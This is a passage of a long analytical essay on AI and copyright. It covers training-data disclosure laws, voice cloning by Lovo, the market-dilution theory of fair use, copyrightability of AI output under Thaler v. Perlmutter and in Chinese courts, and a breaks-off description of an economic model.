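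*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, rejects the court's reasoning on jurisdiction and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. A commentary for the Cross-Border Data Forum had questioned the size of the fine but treated the findings as hard to dispute. Even so, EU lawmakers designed the single-regulator system to spare companies 27 separate investigations, and they presumably want foreign firms to open European offices. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, comes close to describing regulatory arbitrage when it tells AI companies that the choice of country is "a strategic lever for risk management".

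OpenAI may therefore have broken a rule and paid nothing so far, though the Irish regulator can still take up the case. The fine was only about 0.05 percent of OpenAI's reported 2025 costs. OpenAI would save more by not getting consent from everyone mentioned on the web. Getting that consent would be impossible, but the law may not require it. In May 2025 a Cologne appeals court refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts without consent. The court preliminarily accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because users could object to the use of their posts.

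European countries exempt journalism from much of the GDPR, so AI firms probably face stricter rules on personal data than newspapers do. Privacy law would not help most creators much anyway, because the GDPR protects information about a person, and a novelist's complaint is about the use of her sentences.

### Describing the training data

Laws requiring AI developers to describe their training data are new, and they don't apply to the developers' older competitors. A human author, for example, has no duty to publish a list of the books she has read.

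Besides its rule on copyright policies, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, a large provider must list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, but need not list individual works. A photographer might learn that a developer scraped her agency's site, but not whether it took her pictures. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

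California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to provide a high-level description of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. The law sets no penalty of its own.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the California law three days before it took effect. xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were distinctive enough.

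Openly challenging a law in court is hardly avoidance. A developer that publishes two vague paragraphs may be doing what the law asks, because a "high-level" summary can be very general. The evidence that any of this saves money is weak. Writing a summary costs almost nothing, so any real saving would come from lawsuits that owners never file because they cannot tell whose work a developer used. Nobody has estimated this saving, but it could be substantial, since the record companies learned where Suno had got its recordings only by suing and demanding an answer.

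### Performers, voices and union terms

Copyright protects a recording of a voice but not the voice itself. Federal law lets others make a new recording that imitates an old one. State law protects voices, usually as a "right of publicity", and it applied to human imitators long before AI. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. A jury awarded her $400,000.

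The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought a modern version of that case against Lovo, which sells AI-generated voices. Lovo employees had hired them anonymously through Fiverr, a freelancing website. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. Lovo then used the recordings to clone their voices and sold the clones under other names. Lehrman found out when he heard his voice on a podcast about the dangers of AI to actors.

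In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken allowed the actors' contract claims to proceed, along with claims under a New York law that forbids commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. He dismissed the claim that the cloned voices infringed copyright, because of the federal rule on imitation. He ruled only on the complaint, so Lovo can still contest the facts, but the case shows that a performer can have a claim even when she has none under copyright. Lim's *Polyphonic AI Regulation* goes further and proposes a new data right, partly modelled on the right of publicity.

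If the actors prove their case, Lovo broke a rule and will pay later. It avoided paying for two voice licences, which could have cost much more than the $1,600 it paid, but the actors never had the chance to name a price. By contrast, no one has a right of publicity in an AI voice that resembles nobody in particular.

AI-generated characters also do not incur the pay and benefits owed to union actors. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, had a minimum rate of $1,246 a day for film and television from July 2025. Employers also contribute to the union's pension and health plans, and pay residuals, which are further sums each time a production is reused. Union terms bind only the employers who sign them and have never applied to software, so a firm that makes an AI-generated character has not evaded a duty. Under the contract that followed the 2023 strike, a studio that has signed must notify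 the union and bargain over payment if it wants to use a synthetic performer in place of an actor.

Union contracts determine who gets a screen credit, but American law gives writers no general right to be named by those who learn from their work. The closest rule is section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts removing the author's name and copyright notice from a work. Ziff Davis persuaded Judge Stein to let a claim under this section proceed against OpenAI. In September 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit refused to turn the section into a broad new source of liability, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). Mullin's employer, EFF, welcomed the ruling.

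The clearest saving discussed here is on performers, and it affects prices more than free training data does. A studio pays actors for each day of work, so its wage bill grows with every film, whereas a flat training fee stays the same. Most of the saving comes from not needing the actor at all, and union terms only increase it. Performers are also a poor guide to creators outside film, television and other unionised work. Freelance illustrators and novelists in the United States generally have no guaranteed minimum pay, pension contributions or residuals, so an AI firm that competes with them has no union terms to avoid.

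### The comparison with Uber

Critics often compare AI firms to Uber, which entered many cities without taxi licences. Uber said it was a technology company that connected drivers with passengers. Medallions, the permits that New York's yellow cabs need, once sold for more than $1 million but then lost most of their value. Uber was already a huge company when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it provided a transport service, which meant member states could license it.

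Suno's history looks similar, since it took a licence from Warner only after unlicensed recordings had helped it grow. In both cases, a firm that waited for permission would have lost the market to a competitor that didn't.

The comparison with Uber fails because the products differ. Taxi rules covered paid rides, which Uber sold, so a city could extend them to Uber and raise the cost of every trip. Nobody needs a licence to write a story or draw a picture. Uber also had to find a driver for each ride and pay enough to keep that driver on the road, whereas a song generator needs no musician for the next song. If the courts decide that Suno unlawfully ripped its training data from YouTube, it will owe damages for those downloads, but the judgment will add nothing to the cost of making another song.

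## Why can AI output compete with the works it learned from without infringing them?

A song made by an AI generator usually doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. To win an infringement claim, a copyright owner has to show that the generated song copies protected expression from her own song and that the two are substantially similar. A shared subject, genre, mood or way of singing isn't enough, because anyone may use those, as well as facts and techniques. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that most output from generative AI contains no protected expression from the works used in training.

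### A thousand harbours

Suppose an illustrator makes her living from pictures of harbours at night. She draws with a thick, waxy line in four shades of blue, and every picture has one lit orange window. Art directors easily recognise her work. A developer copies the 400 pictures she has put online, along with billions of other people's, and trains an image generator on them. A greeting-card company then types her name into the generator and asks for a thousand new harbour pictures.

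Her reproduction right covers the developer's 400 copies, so the developer needs a licence or a defence. In the United States the defence is fair use, and as of early December 2026 courts had not agreed on whether it applies. The model's weights are a further copy only if the model has memorised one of her pictures. If training only adjusted the weights towards thick lines and shades of blue, they contain nothing she owns.

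If three of the thousand pictures closely match ones she has published, with the same crane leaning over the same two boats and the same dog at the end of the quay, those three probably infringe her copyright. Selling cards of them probably does too, even if nobody at the card company had seen the originals.

The other 997 show harbours she never drew. They have her blues, waxy line and orange window, but the boats, buildings and viewpoint are new. The reproduction right does not cover them, because they share only her style. Her adaptation right doesn't cover them either, since an adaptation also has to take a substantial amount of her original expression. Trade mark or publicity law might give her a claim if the company sold the cards under her name, but it can sell them under its own.

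Style and expression are not always easy to separate, and the Copyright Office notes that copying someone's style may sometimes also copy protected elements. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, for example. If a lamplighter in a crooked hat appeared in all of an illustrator's pictures, she would have a good claim against any card that included him. An artist known for her characters is therefore in a stronger position than one known for her drawing style.

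Atkinson (2025), in *Unfair Learning*, also quotes Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office. She argues that if a model can produce recognisable riffs on an artist's work, it presumably trained on that work, so the imitation is evidence of earlier copying. This would help the illustrator prove that the developer used her pictures, which is often difficult. But it would not make the 997 cards unlawful, and her claim over the training would still depend on fair use.

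### What a filter removes

AI firms and copyright owners disagree about how well filters and other safeguards work. But in the illustrator's case, even a perfect output filter that compared each new picture with everything in the training set would block only the three near-copies and let the other 997 through.

A filter that blocked the 997 would have to block a style, and no copyright rule requires that. The developer could refuse requests that name the illustrator, but the card company could then ask for night harbours in four blues with a thick waxy line and a single orange window, and get much the same cards.

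The filter also helps the developer defend its training as fair use. The Copyright Office thinks the third fair use factor, the amount taken, weighs less heavily against a developer whose safeguards keep copied material from the public. So the filter removes the illustrator's only good claim over the output and weakens her claim over the training, while nearly all the cards stay on sale.

By contrast, EFF suggests in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic in the song lyrics case, that some filters block fair uses and mislead the public about what the law allows.

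### Market dilution

The illustrator has one other way to use the 997 cards in her case. The cards themselves infringe nothing, but under the theory of market dilution, a court deciding whether fair use excuses the 400 copies could treat the business the cards take from her as market harm. The theory would not give her any right over her style, and competition would count only against a firm that had copied her work and relied on fair use to excuse the copying.

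Judge Vince Chhabria gave the fullest account of the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, although he ruled for Meta. He took the purpose of copyright to be preserving the incentive for humans to create. On that view, market harm, the fourth fair use factor, can defeat a fair use defense even when the use is highly transformative.

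Meta argued that the factor covers only output that is itself infringing. Chhabria replied that someone who buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other, whether or not the text is similar. He called this indirect substitution, an idea from a 2024 article by Matthew Sag, who had argued that the law should not count it. Chhabria distinguished it from the harm from a parody, which may destroy demand for the original but doesn't replace it.

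He also had to address older rulings that let software firms copy a rival's code and then compete with that rival. In those cases, he wrote, the competing product did not benefit from the creative expression in the copied code. A language model does benefit from the expression in the books it copies, because it writes better after training on well-written ones.

Courts had not needed the theory before because copiers used to make one new work at a time. One similar novel barely affects another's sales, but a model can produce millions. Under the fourth fair use factor, judges must also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did.

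Chhabria expected the damage to be uneven. He thought readers would still want Agatha Christie, but AI novels might keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough books to keep writing. He expected image generators to greatly affect the market for pictures, and thought that news, gardening books and the typical romance or spy novel were vulnerable to AI competition. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He thought some training, such as by a nonprofit for medical research, might be fair use even if it caused some dilution.

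The Copyright Office had reached a similar view the month before, in a pre-publication version of its report, which does not bind courts. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. It expected authors to sell fewer books and readers to have more trouble finding them. Unlike Chhabria, it addressed style directly, and thought that imitation made possible by training could harm a creator's market even when no single picture or page is substantially similar to the creator's work.

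The Office also warned that AI songs could dilute royalty pools. Suppose a music service shares out $400,000 in a month, and listeners play human-made songs 100 million times. Each play earns 0.4 cents. If AI songs add another 25 million plays, each play earns 0.32 cents, and the musicians lose a fifth of their income from the pool even though people listen to them as much as before. The Office cited a North Carolina musician whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Because the plays were allegedly fraudulent, the case shows how a pool can be drained but not whether listeners choose AI music.

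### What a plaintiff would have to prove

The authors suing Meta did not mention dilution in their complaint. Late in the case they cited a few pages in which one of their experts discussed reports of AI-written books flooding Amazon. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, at least in the short period afterward. Chhabria called the authors' case speculation.

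He then set out the inferences a court would have to draw to find that a model had diluted the market for someone's books. The table pairs each inference with the kind of evidence that would most naturally support it.

| What the author has to show | Evidence that might show it |
|---|---|
| The defendant's own model can write competing books | Tests of that model, since a developer can limit the length of its output |
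| People use it to write them | The developer's usage records, and statements from sellers |
| Readers buy them instead of books by people | Sales across the genre before and after the AI books arrived |
| Readers buy them instead of this author's books | Her sales compared with those of similar authors in genres with few AI books |
| Training on copyrighted books made the model better at this | A comparison with a model trained without them |

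The last requirement is the hardest. Chhabria thought the right comparison was with a world in which developers had not trained language models on copyrighted books, rather than a world without language models. That helps an author in one respect, because she doesn't have to show that her own novel made any difference to the model. But if a model trained on out-of-copyright and licensed books would have produced 80 of every 100 AI romances now on sale, only the other 20 count toward her harm. As developers build more good models from licensed material, the harm an author can blame on unlicensed copying shrinks.

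Meta's employees said that books were the best training material they could think of, and its lawyers argued that it needed whole books because models work better with more good text. That argument helped Meta justify how much it had copied, but Chhabria noted that it hurt Meta on market harm, because a model trained on whole books is better at writing books that compete with them.

He did not require much evidence, writing that anything a jury could have relied on would have sent the question to trial. The plaintiffs were also a poor fit for the theory, since most were famous and their readers presumably want books by them in particular. A little-known romance writer with ten years of monthly sales figures would have a better case.

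### Arguments against dilution

Judge William Alsup had already rejected the same theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He said the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is* connects his view to *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals court ruling that excused a firm for copying video games to make compatible ones. The *Sega* court said the resulting growth in creative expression was exactly what the Copyright Act was meant to promote. Chhabria thought the schoolchildren comparison was "inapt" because no child can turn out countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and effort.

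In its September 2026 statement supporting OpenAI's position on training, the Justice Department called Chhabria's analysis "deeply flawed". It made two main objections, according to a summary on law professor Edward Lee's blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The first is that judges must assess each use of a work separately, so they should not count a model's output against its training. The second is that output in the same genre as a work does not harm the work's market in the legal sense unless the two are substantially similar.

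The Department illustrated this with Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to study his sentences. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, the Department argued that under Chhabria's reasoning she might have owed Hemingway whenever her later writing competed with his. The example does not fit Chhabria's theory well, because he had said that one writer producing one similar work at a time would rarely cause enough harm to matter, and Didion could not have written enough to flood a market.

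The objection about separate uses is more serious. When a user asks a chatbot for a romance novel, the user's choice comes between the developer's copying and the author's lost sale. EFF argues that courts should ignore what third parties do with a general-purpose tool. But that would leave courts with almost no harm to consider under the fourth factor in a training case. Nobody reads the copies inside a data centre, so training alone can hardly reduce anyone's sales, and the harm can only come from what the finished model produces.

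EFF also relies on the rule that market harm must concern something copyright protects. In the Google Books case, the federal appeals court for New York accepted that a reader might not buy a book after finding the fact she needed in a search extract, but it did not count the lost sale because nobody owns facts. EFF applies the same reasoning to style, arguing that a new song takes nothing belonging to an older song's owner by satisfying a listener who wants a similar sound. EFF cites *Yonay v. Paramount*, a 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for California, for the principle that a use is harmful under copyright law only if it shares substantial amounts of the original expression.

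This is the best legal argument against dilution, and Chhabria's answer is incomplete. He said the model had benefited from the authors' expression during training. That explains why the copying was valuable to Meta, but it doesn't show that readers who buy AI romances are buying anything the authors owned. A court has to decide whether the protected expression must reach the buyer, or whether the developer's use of it to build the competing product is enough.

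Lee goes further and considers the theory unconstitutional. The US Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their own writings, and in his view that cannot include protection from general competition. He also thinks that penalising lawful new expression because a disfavoured group made it violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The First Amendment argument seems overstated, since a finding of dilution doesn't ban any output. It removes an excuse for copying, and a developer who had licensed the books could publish as many novels as it liked.

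Authors Alliance worries that a rule made for AI would also restrict other people who copy. In its brief in the OpenAI case, the group warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Writers also depend on fair use. Under a broad version of dilution, a critic who quotes from crime novels in a guide to writing them might have the novels her readers go on to write counted against her. Chhabria's requirement that the harm be substantial would protect her for as long as judges apply it.

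### Dilution in *Ross* and the OpenAI case

The search engine in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* generated no text, so it could not dilute a market by flooding it with new works. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity still raised dilution in a brief, listing it as one of three harms along with direct substitution and the loss of licensing markets. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) suggested that the judges' treatment of market harm could reveal a lot about other AI cases. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw.

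Montgomery-Reeves based the September 2026 ruling on Ross's ambition to compete directly with Westlaw, so dilution remains an open question in the Third Circuit. The ruling somewhat weakens the Justice Department's position, because the competition that counted against Ross did not come from infringing output. AI firms can reply that a general chatbot is not a replacement for any one product, whereas Ross hoped to replace Westlaw.

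Judge Sidney Stein will have to address the question more directly in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Hendrix, the publishers say that unlicensed copying has produced products that compete with their work. Rijo reports that several briefs on OpenAI's side attack dilution. The Copyright Alliance argues that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that even a transformative purpose would not settle whether the use is fair.

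In his brief, Sag still maintains that individual copyrights are poorly suited to addressing speculative harm to creators collectively, but he now allows that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as market harm in appropriate circumstances. This moves him slightly closer to Chhabria, who had cited him for the opposing view.

The New York appeals court's precedents, which bind Stein, help both sides. The Google Books ruling favours OpenAI, especially against newspapers, because much of what a reader gets from a chatbot's account of the news is fact. But in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the same court inferred market harm because it was self-evident, and said that copyright owners need not produce their own sales data. Chhabria, however, refused to make the same inference about Llama, because the Internet Archive was giving readers whole copies of the publishers' books.

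Chhabria thought news was among the markets most exposed to dilution, because readers want a clear and accurate account and may not care who wrote it. But for the same reason, people may read the *New York Times* for the facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

### People learn without paying

Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren is part of a broader argument that people have always learned from each other's work without paying to do so. A student who spends a year studying the illustrator's harbours and then paints her own owes the illustrator nothing. AI firms argue that they shouldn't have to pay either.

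Training extracts patterns of line, colour and composition. Anyone is free to use these patterns, and it is hard to see why it should matter whether a person or a program noticed them.

The comparison with a student is weaker on how the learning takes place. A developer has to copy every file it trains on, while a student can look at a picture without copying it and so needs no defence. The law also doesn't generally let people copy things in order to learn. The Copyright Office points out that a student could not copy all the books in a library to educate herself, but would have to buy or borrow them.

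Atkinson's paper centres on the claim that every fair use argument for generative AI applies at least as well to a person who wants to download novels, films and songs. He argues that if courts accepted those arguments for everyone, hardly anyone would have to pay for a copyrighted work again. He concludes that a firm that wants to learn from works as freely as a person does should also pay for them as a person must. He limits the argument to for-profit, general-purpose AI and leaves nonprofit research aside.

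Atkinson's argument is almost impossible to answer when a firm used pirate libraries, but it helps creators much less when the firm has paid. Equal treatment would cost a developer about $20 for a book, and perhaps nothing for a picture that anyone can look at online. Atkinson replies that free to view does not mean free to copy. Even if he is right, his argument covers the copies, not the output, so it does not apply to the 997 harbours.

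Other critics say that machines learn differently from people. The Copyright Office observes that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training makes perfect copies. The training set does contain perfect copies, but a finished model, like a reader, has lost most of the detail, except for the works it has memorised.

Machines also read far more than people do. Atkinson doubts that even the most ambitious reader could finish more than a couple of novels a day. At two a day, reading the seven million pirated books that Anthropic downloaded would take about 9,600 years. This difference in reading speed doesn't itself harm authors, who lose money only when someone writes quickly.

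The difference in output between people and machines is hard to dismiss. The student needs years to master the waxy line. After that she might finish a picture a day, and she has to charge enough to live on. Those limits have always kept competition over style tolerable without being written into the law. The legal scholar Robert Brauneis, whom the Copyright Office quotes, argues that copyright's exclusive rights are premised on human limitations that generative models don't have.

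Alsup's comparison still has some force here because he was talking about schoolchildren in general. Millions of people learn to write every year, and together they produce far more than any novelist could outsell. Few people think schools should pay novelists for this, so a large number of competing works cannot be enough to make the learning unfair. Each competing work now costs almost nothing to make, but a court that used cost as its test would have to decide how low a cost makes the learning unfair.

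Critics also point to the power of the companies. The student can work for only one client at a time, while a developer that owns a model can rent the same skill to every card company at once. Meta estimated in the *Kadrey* case that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, which makes it look unfair that the illustrator gets nothing.

But market power doesn't explain why she loses work. Meta lets people download Llama for free, and an image generator released the same way would hurt her more than one owned by a monopolist who charged $50 a picture. Competition law and taxation are more direct ways than copyright to keep a few companies from becoming too powerful.

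### Copyright working as designed

On this view, the law is working as it should, because copyright protects a work from copying and has never protected its maker from a cheaper or better rival. Agatha Christie, for example, could not stop others from writing country-house murder mysteries. EFF accepts that generative AI may be "disruptive, and potentially harmful for some", but says copyright is the wrong way to address those harms and that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether new technology calls for new rules.

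This correctly describes the law on the 997 cards. Even the illustrator has good reasons to want style to stay free for anyone to use. She learned her waxy line by looking at someone else's drawings. If copyright covered a style like four blues and an orange window, studios and picture agencies would buy up styles in their contracts, as they already do with copyrights, and she might be accused of imitating pictures she had drawn for a former client.

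However, calling this result "designed" goes further than the history supports. Congress passed the current Copyright Act in 1976, when only people could imitate a style. Leaving style unprotected therefore exposed artists to competition from other artists, and nobody at the time chose to expose them to competition from software. Courts have also described copyright's purpose both as giving the public a wide supply of creative work and as keeping people willing to create, which used to amount to the same thing. A thousand cheap AI-generated harbour pictures serve the first purpose but may undermine the second.

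EFF's claim that only Congress may respond is also too strong. The Supreme Court has told judges to be careful about extending copyright to new technology, but it has also said that fair use is flexible and takes account of significant changes in technology. A judge who counts dilution against fair use is declining to extend a defence to copying that the statute already forbids, not creating a new right over style.

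Even so, dilution would be a poor fit for the illustrator's loss. The fourth factor concerns the market for the work the developer copied, in her case the 400 pictures already online. The Copyright Alliance told the Copyright Office that AI often harms a creator's whole body of work, or the market more broadly, and asked for that harm to count. But an illustrator lives largely on commissions. When the card company generates its harbour pictures instead of hiring her, she loses the fee for picture 401, which she hasn't drawn and so has no copyright in.

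## Does it help human creators that AI output often cannot be copyrighted?

A card company that generates its pictures with AI instead of hiring an illustrator probably won't own the copyright in them. US copyright law requires a human author, so a rival could reprint the cards, and the company could do little about it. Some supporters of artists think this protects artists better than any lawsuit over AI training, because a business that wants to own its pictures still has to pay someone to draw them.

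### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture made by a system he had built, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025.

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Millett looked at how the Act uses the word. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The author's widow or children can inherit some of the rights, and a sale needs the owner's signature. None of this makes sense for a machine, and the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of what its employees write. Millett answered that the employer is only "considered" the author under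 the Act, and that a person still has to make the work.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines made it sound. The court said that people can still hold copyright in works they make with AI. It didn't decide whether building and running the machine made Thaler himself the author, because he had waived that argument.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). Thaler had asked in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether copyright can cover AI output that lacks "a direct, traditional authorial contribution" by a person. Declining a case sets no precedent, so other appeals courts remain free to disagree with the ruling.

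### Prompts, selection and editing

Most AI pictures are made because a person asked for them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) addresses this more common situation and concludes that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author, at least with the technology available in January 2025. The Office tested a prompt for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The generator filled in everything the prompt left open, including the clothes under the robe, and showed a human hand holding the newspaper. Repeated prompting doesn't help either, because effort alone earns no copyright, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*.

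Sag and two other law professors disagreed, telling the Office that a person who gives detailed enough instructions should count as the author. But Universal Music Group, which was suing AI music firms, compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it.

A person can still own part of a work that contains AI material. An artist who uses her own drawing as input to an image generator keeps her rights in whatever parts of it remain visible in the output. Someone who creatively edits AI output, or creatively selects and arranges it, owns the edits or the arrangement. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds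 of works containing AI material on this basis.

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position on prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He told the Office that he entered at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won an art prize at a state fair. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen likens Midjourney to a camera, and the Office says he is claiming expression that Midjourney created. In August 2025, Allen asked Judge William Martinez to rule without a trial, and the Office made its own request in January 2026. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a decision. If Allen wins, a company could own the copyright in pictures that an employee made by entering many prompts, without hiring an artist.

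### Chinese courts and AI images

Chinese courts have been more generous to people who write prompts. A man named Li used Stable Diffusion to make a realistic picture of a young woman and posted it online, and a blogger named Liu used it in an article without permission. On 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li. *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) identifies this as the country's first judgment on copyright in AI-generated images.

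Li had chosen and ordered more than 150 prompts, set the generator's parameters, and adjusted the prompts and parameters until the picture matched his idea, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court held that the picture therefore reflected his personal expression. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about $70), according to The Decoder's *Beijing internet court grants copyright to AI-generated image*. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) reports that one of the judges in the Chinese cases later argued that protecting AI output would encourage people to use AI and bring investment into the industry.

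Chinese courts have since set limits on this protection. In March 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of butterfly-shaped chairs because the plaintiff had contributed too little of their own (Technology's Legal Edge, *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright*, 2025). In September 2025, the Beijing Internet Court said that claimants must explain their creative thinking and submit evidence of their prompts, selections and changes (National Law Review, *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, 2025). A court in Xinjiang denied protection to images made with a single click (MLex, *China Xinjiang court rejects copyright protection for one-click AI images*, 2025). A company that generated a thousand cards with one request would probably be denied protection in China too.

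### Doctorow's argument

The novelist Cory Doctorow calls the American rule wonderful news for creative workers in *Supreme Court saves artists from AI*, a March 2026 post on his blog, Pluralistic. He argues that media companies don't like paying artists, but they like it even less when other people take their products for free. To prevent that they need copyright, which requires human authors. A studio could have AI write a script and pay a writer a little to polish it, but its copyright would cover only the writer's changes.

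Doctorow prefers this rule to a new right over AI training. He expects that studios and publishers would make writers and artists sign such a right away in their contracts, whereas no contract can give copyright to a machine's work. The rule also doesn't affect private uses, so a writer who bounces ideas off a chatbot and then writes her own book still holds the copyright.

Copyright in AI output might help creators if some of the money went to the people whose work trained the model, but *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) points out that giving the user of an AI system a monopoly does nothing to make that happen. If the card company owned the copyright in its 997 harbours, it would have no more reason to pay the illustrator than before.

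Still, the argument works only if the business needs to own what it sells, and many don't.

| Use | What the business risks without copyright | Does it still need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| New film character | Others could sell sequels, games and toys | Yes, to design the character |
| New scene with a character people designed | Little, because it still owns the character | Not to draw the scene |
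| Song or novel that might be a hit | Others could sell copies | Yes, if it expects a hit |
| Stock picture | One cheap picture | Hardly |
| Advertising copy | Almost nothing, because a rival can't use text about someone else's product | No |
| Background music | Almost nothing | No |

Doctorow is right about film characters, whose value comes from years of sequels and merchandise that only the owner can sell. Even there, the rule mostly protects the job of inventing the character. Under the Copyright Office's approach, a studio that feeds a human-made drawing of its hero into a generator keeps its rights in the hero wherever he is recognisable in the output. It could generate the next hundred scenes this way and still sue anyone who sold pictures of him.

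The greeting cards are different because a replacement costs almost nothing. If a rival copies one of the company's 997 cards, the company can generate another that afternoon. The rival also gains little from copying, since it could generate its own harbour pictures for about the same price. Ownership matters more for the few cards that sell a million copies.

Some marketers welcome the rule, which Webber (2026) calls good news for them in *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*, a syndicated marketing article. Illustrators, copywriters and composers who live on small commissions therefore get the least help from the rule, although they do much of the work that AI can replace most cheaply.

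The rule seems to affect what people will pay for AI art. Yang and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Li, Cheah and Kim, which found that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent after a US trial court ruled that AI art has no copyright. So at least some buyers had been paying for ownership. But they may not have gone back to human artists, and cheaper AI art is harder for human artists to compete with.

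### Light editing and hidden AI use

A company that wants copyright can often get some of it with little human work. One employee might arrange a hundred AI pictures into a book and repaint parts of the cover. The company would own the copyright in the arrangement and the repainting, which is enough to stop a rival from reprinting the whole book. The rival could lawfully copy single pictures, but it would first have to work out which ones nobody had altered. To register the book, the company only has to state briefly what the human author contributed. Copyright therefore requires some human work, but not as many employees as before.

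The rule also relies heavily on applicants' honesty. They have to disclose any AI material that is more than trivial, but the Copyright Office can't tell which parts a machine made, according to Brookings' *AI and the visual arts*. *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* (Hwang and Yang, 2025) associates disclosure with harm to creative workers, which gives freelancers a reason not to disclose. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling but predicts that it will have little practical effect. Thaler lost because he listed the machine as the author on his application, and few other applicants will do that.

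Large studios take a bigger risk by hiding AI use, because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand their records. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for infringement, and in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered them to produce some data on their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. A stock library whose pictures earn a few dollars each is unlikely to face such a demand.

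Writers might not welcome strict enforcement either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a Harvard Law Review chapter, notes that a screenwriter can in theory give a studio a lightly changed AI script as her own work. If the law clearly denied copyright to such scripts, studios would have to monitor how their writers work. In their 2023 strike, Hollywood writers instead bargained for a contract that lets them use AI but doesn't let studios require it.

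### Yang and Zhang's model

Doctorow treats the rule on AI output separately from the question of whether AI firms should pay for training. Yang and Zhang, who work in business and law respectively, argue that the two issues affect each other. They first circulated their paper in February 2024 and revised it in December 2025.

Their mathematical model covers two periods. At the start, a regulator sets the fee *f* that the AI firm owes for each work it trains on, with zero representing fair use, and φ, the protection AI output gets compared with human work, with 1 meaning equal protection. Creators then choose whether to work by hand, use AI or make nothing. Each creator has a skill level, *x*, between 0 and 1.

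- By hand, and with no training fee, she expects to earn β*x* − *c*H. Her chance of making a good work is *x*, β is the share of its value she can collect, and *c*H is what it costs her to make.
- With AI, she expects φβ[λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*] − *c*A − *p*. Here *X* is the quality of the AI model, λ is how much of the job it does, *c*A is her own, lower cost, and *p* is the price of the tool.

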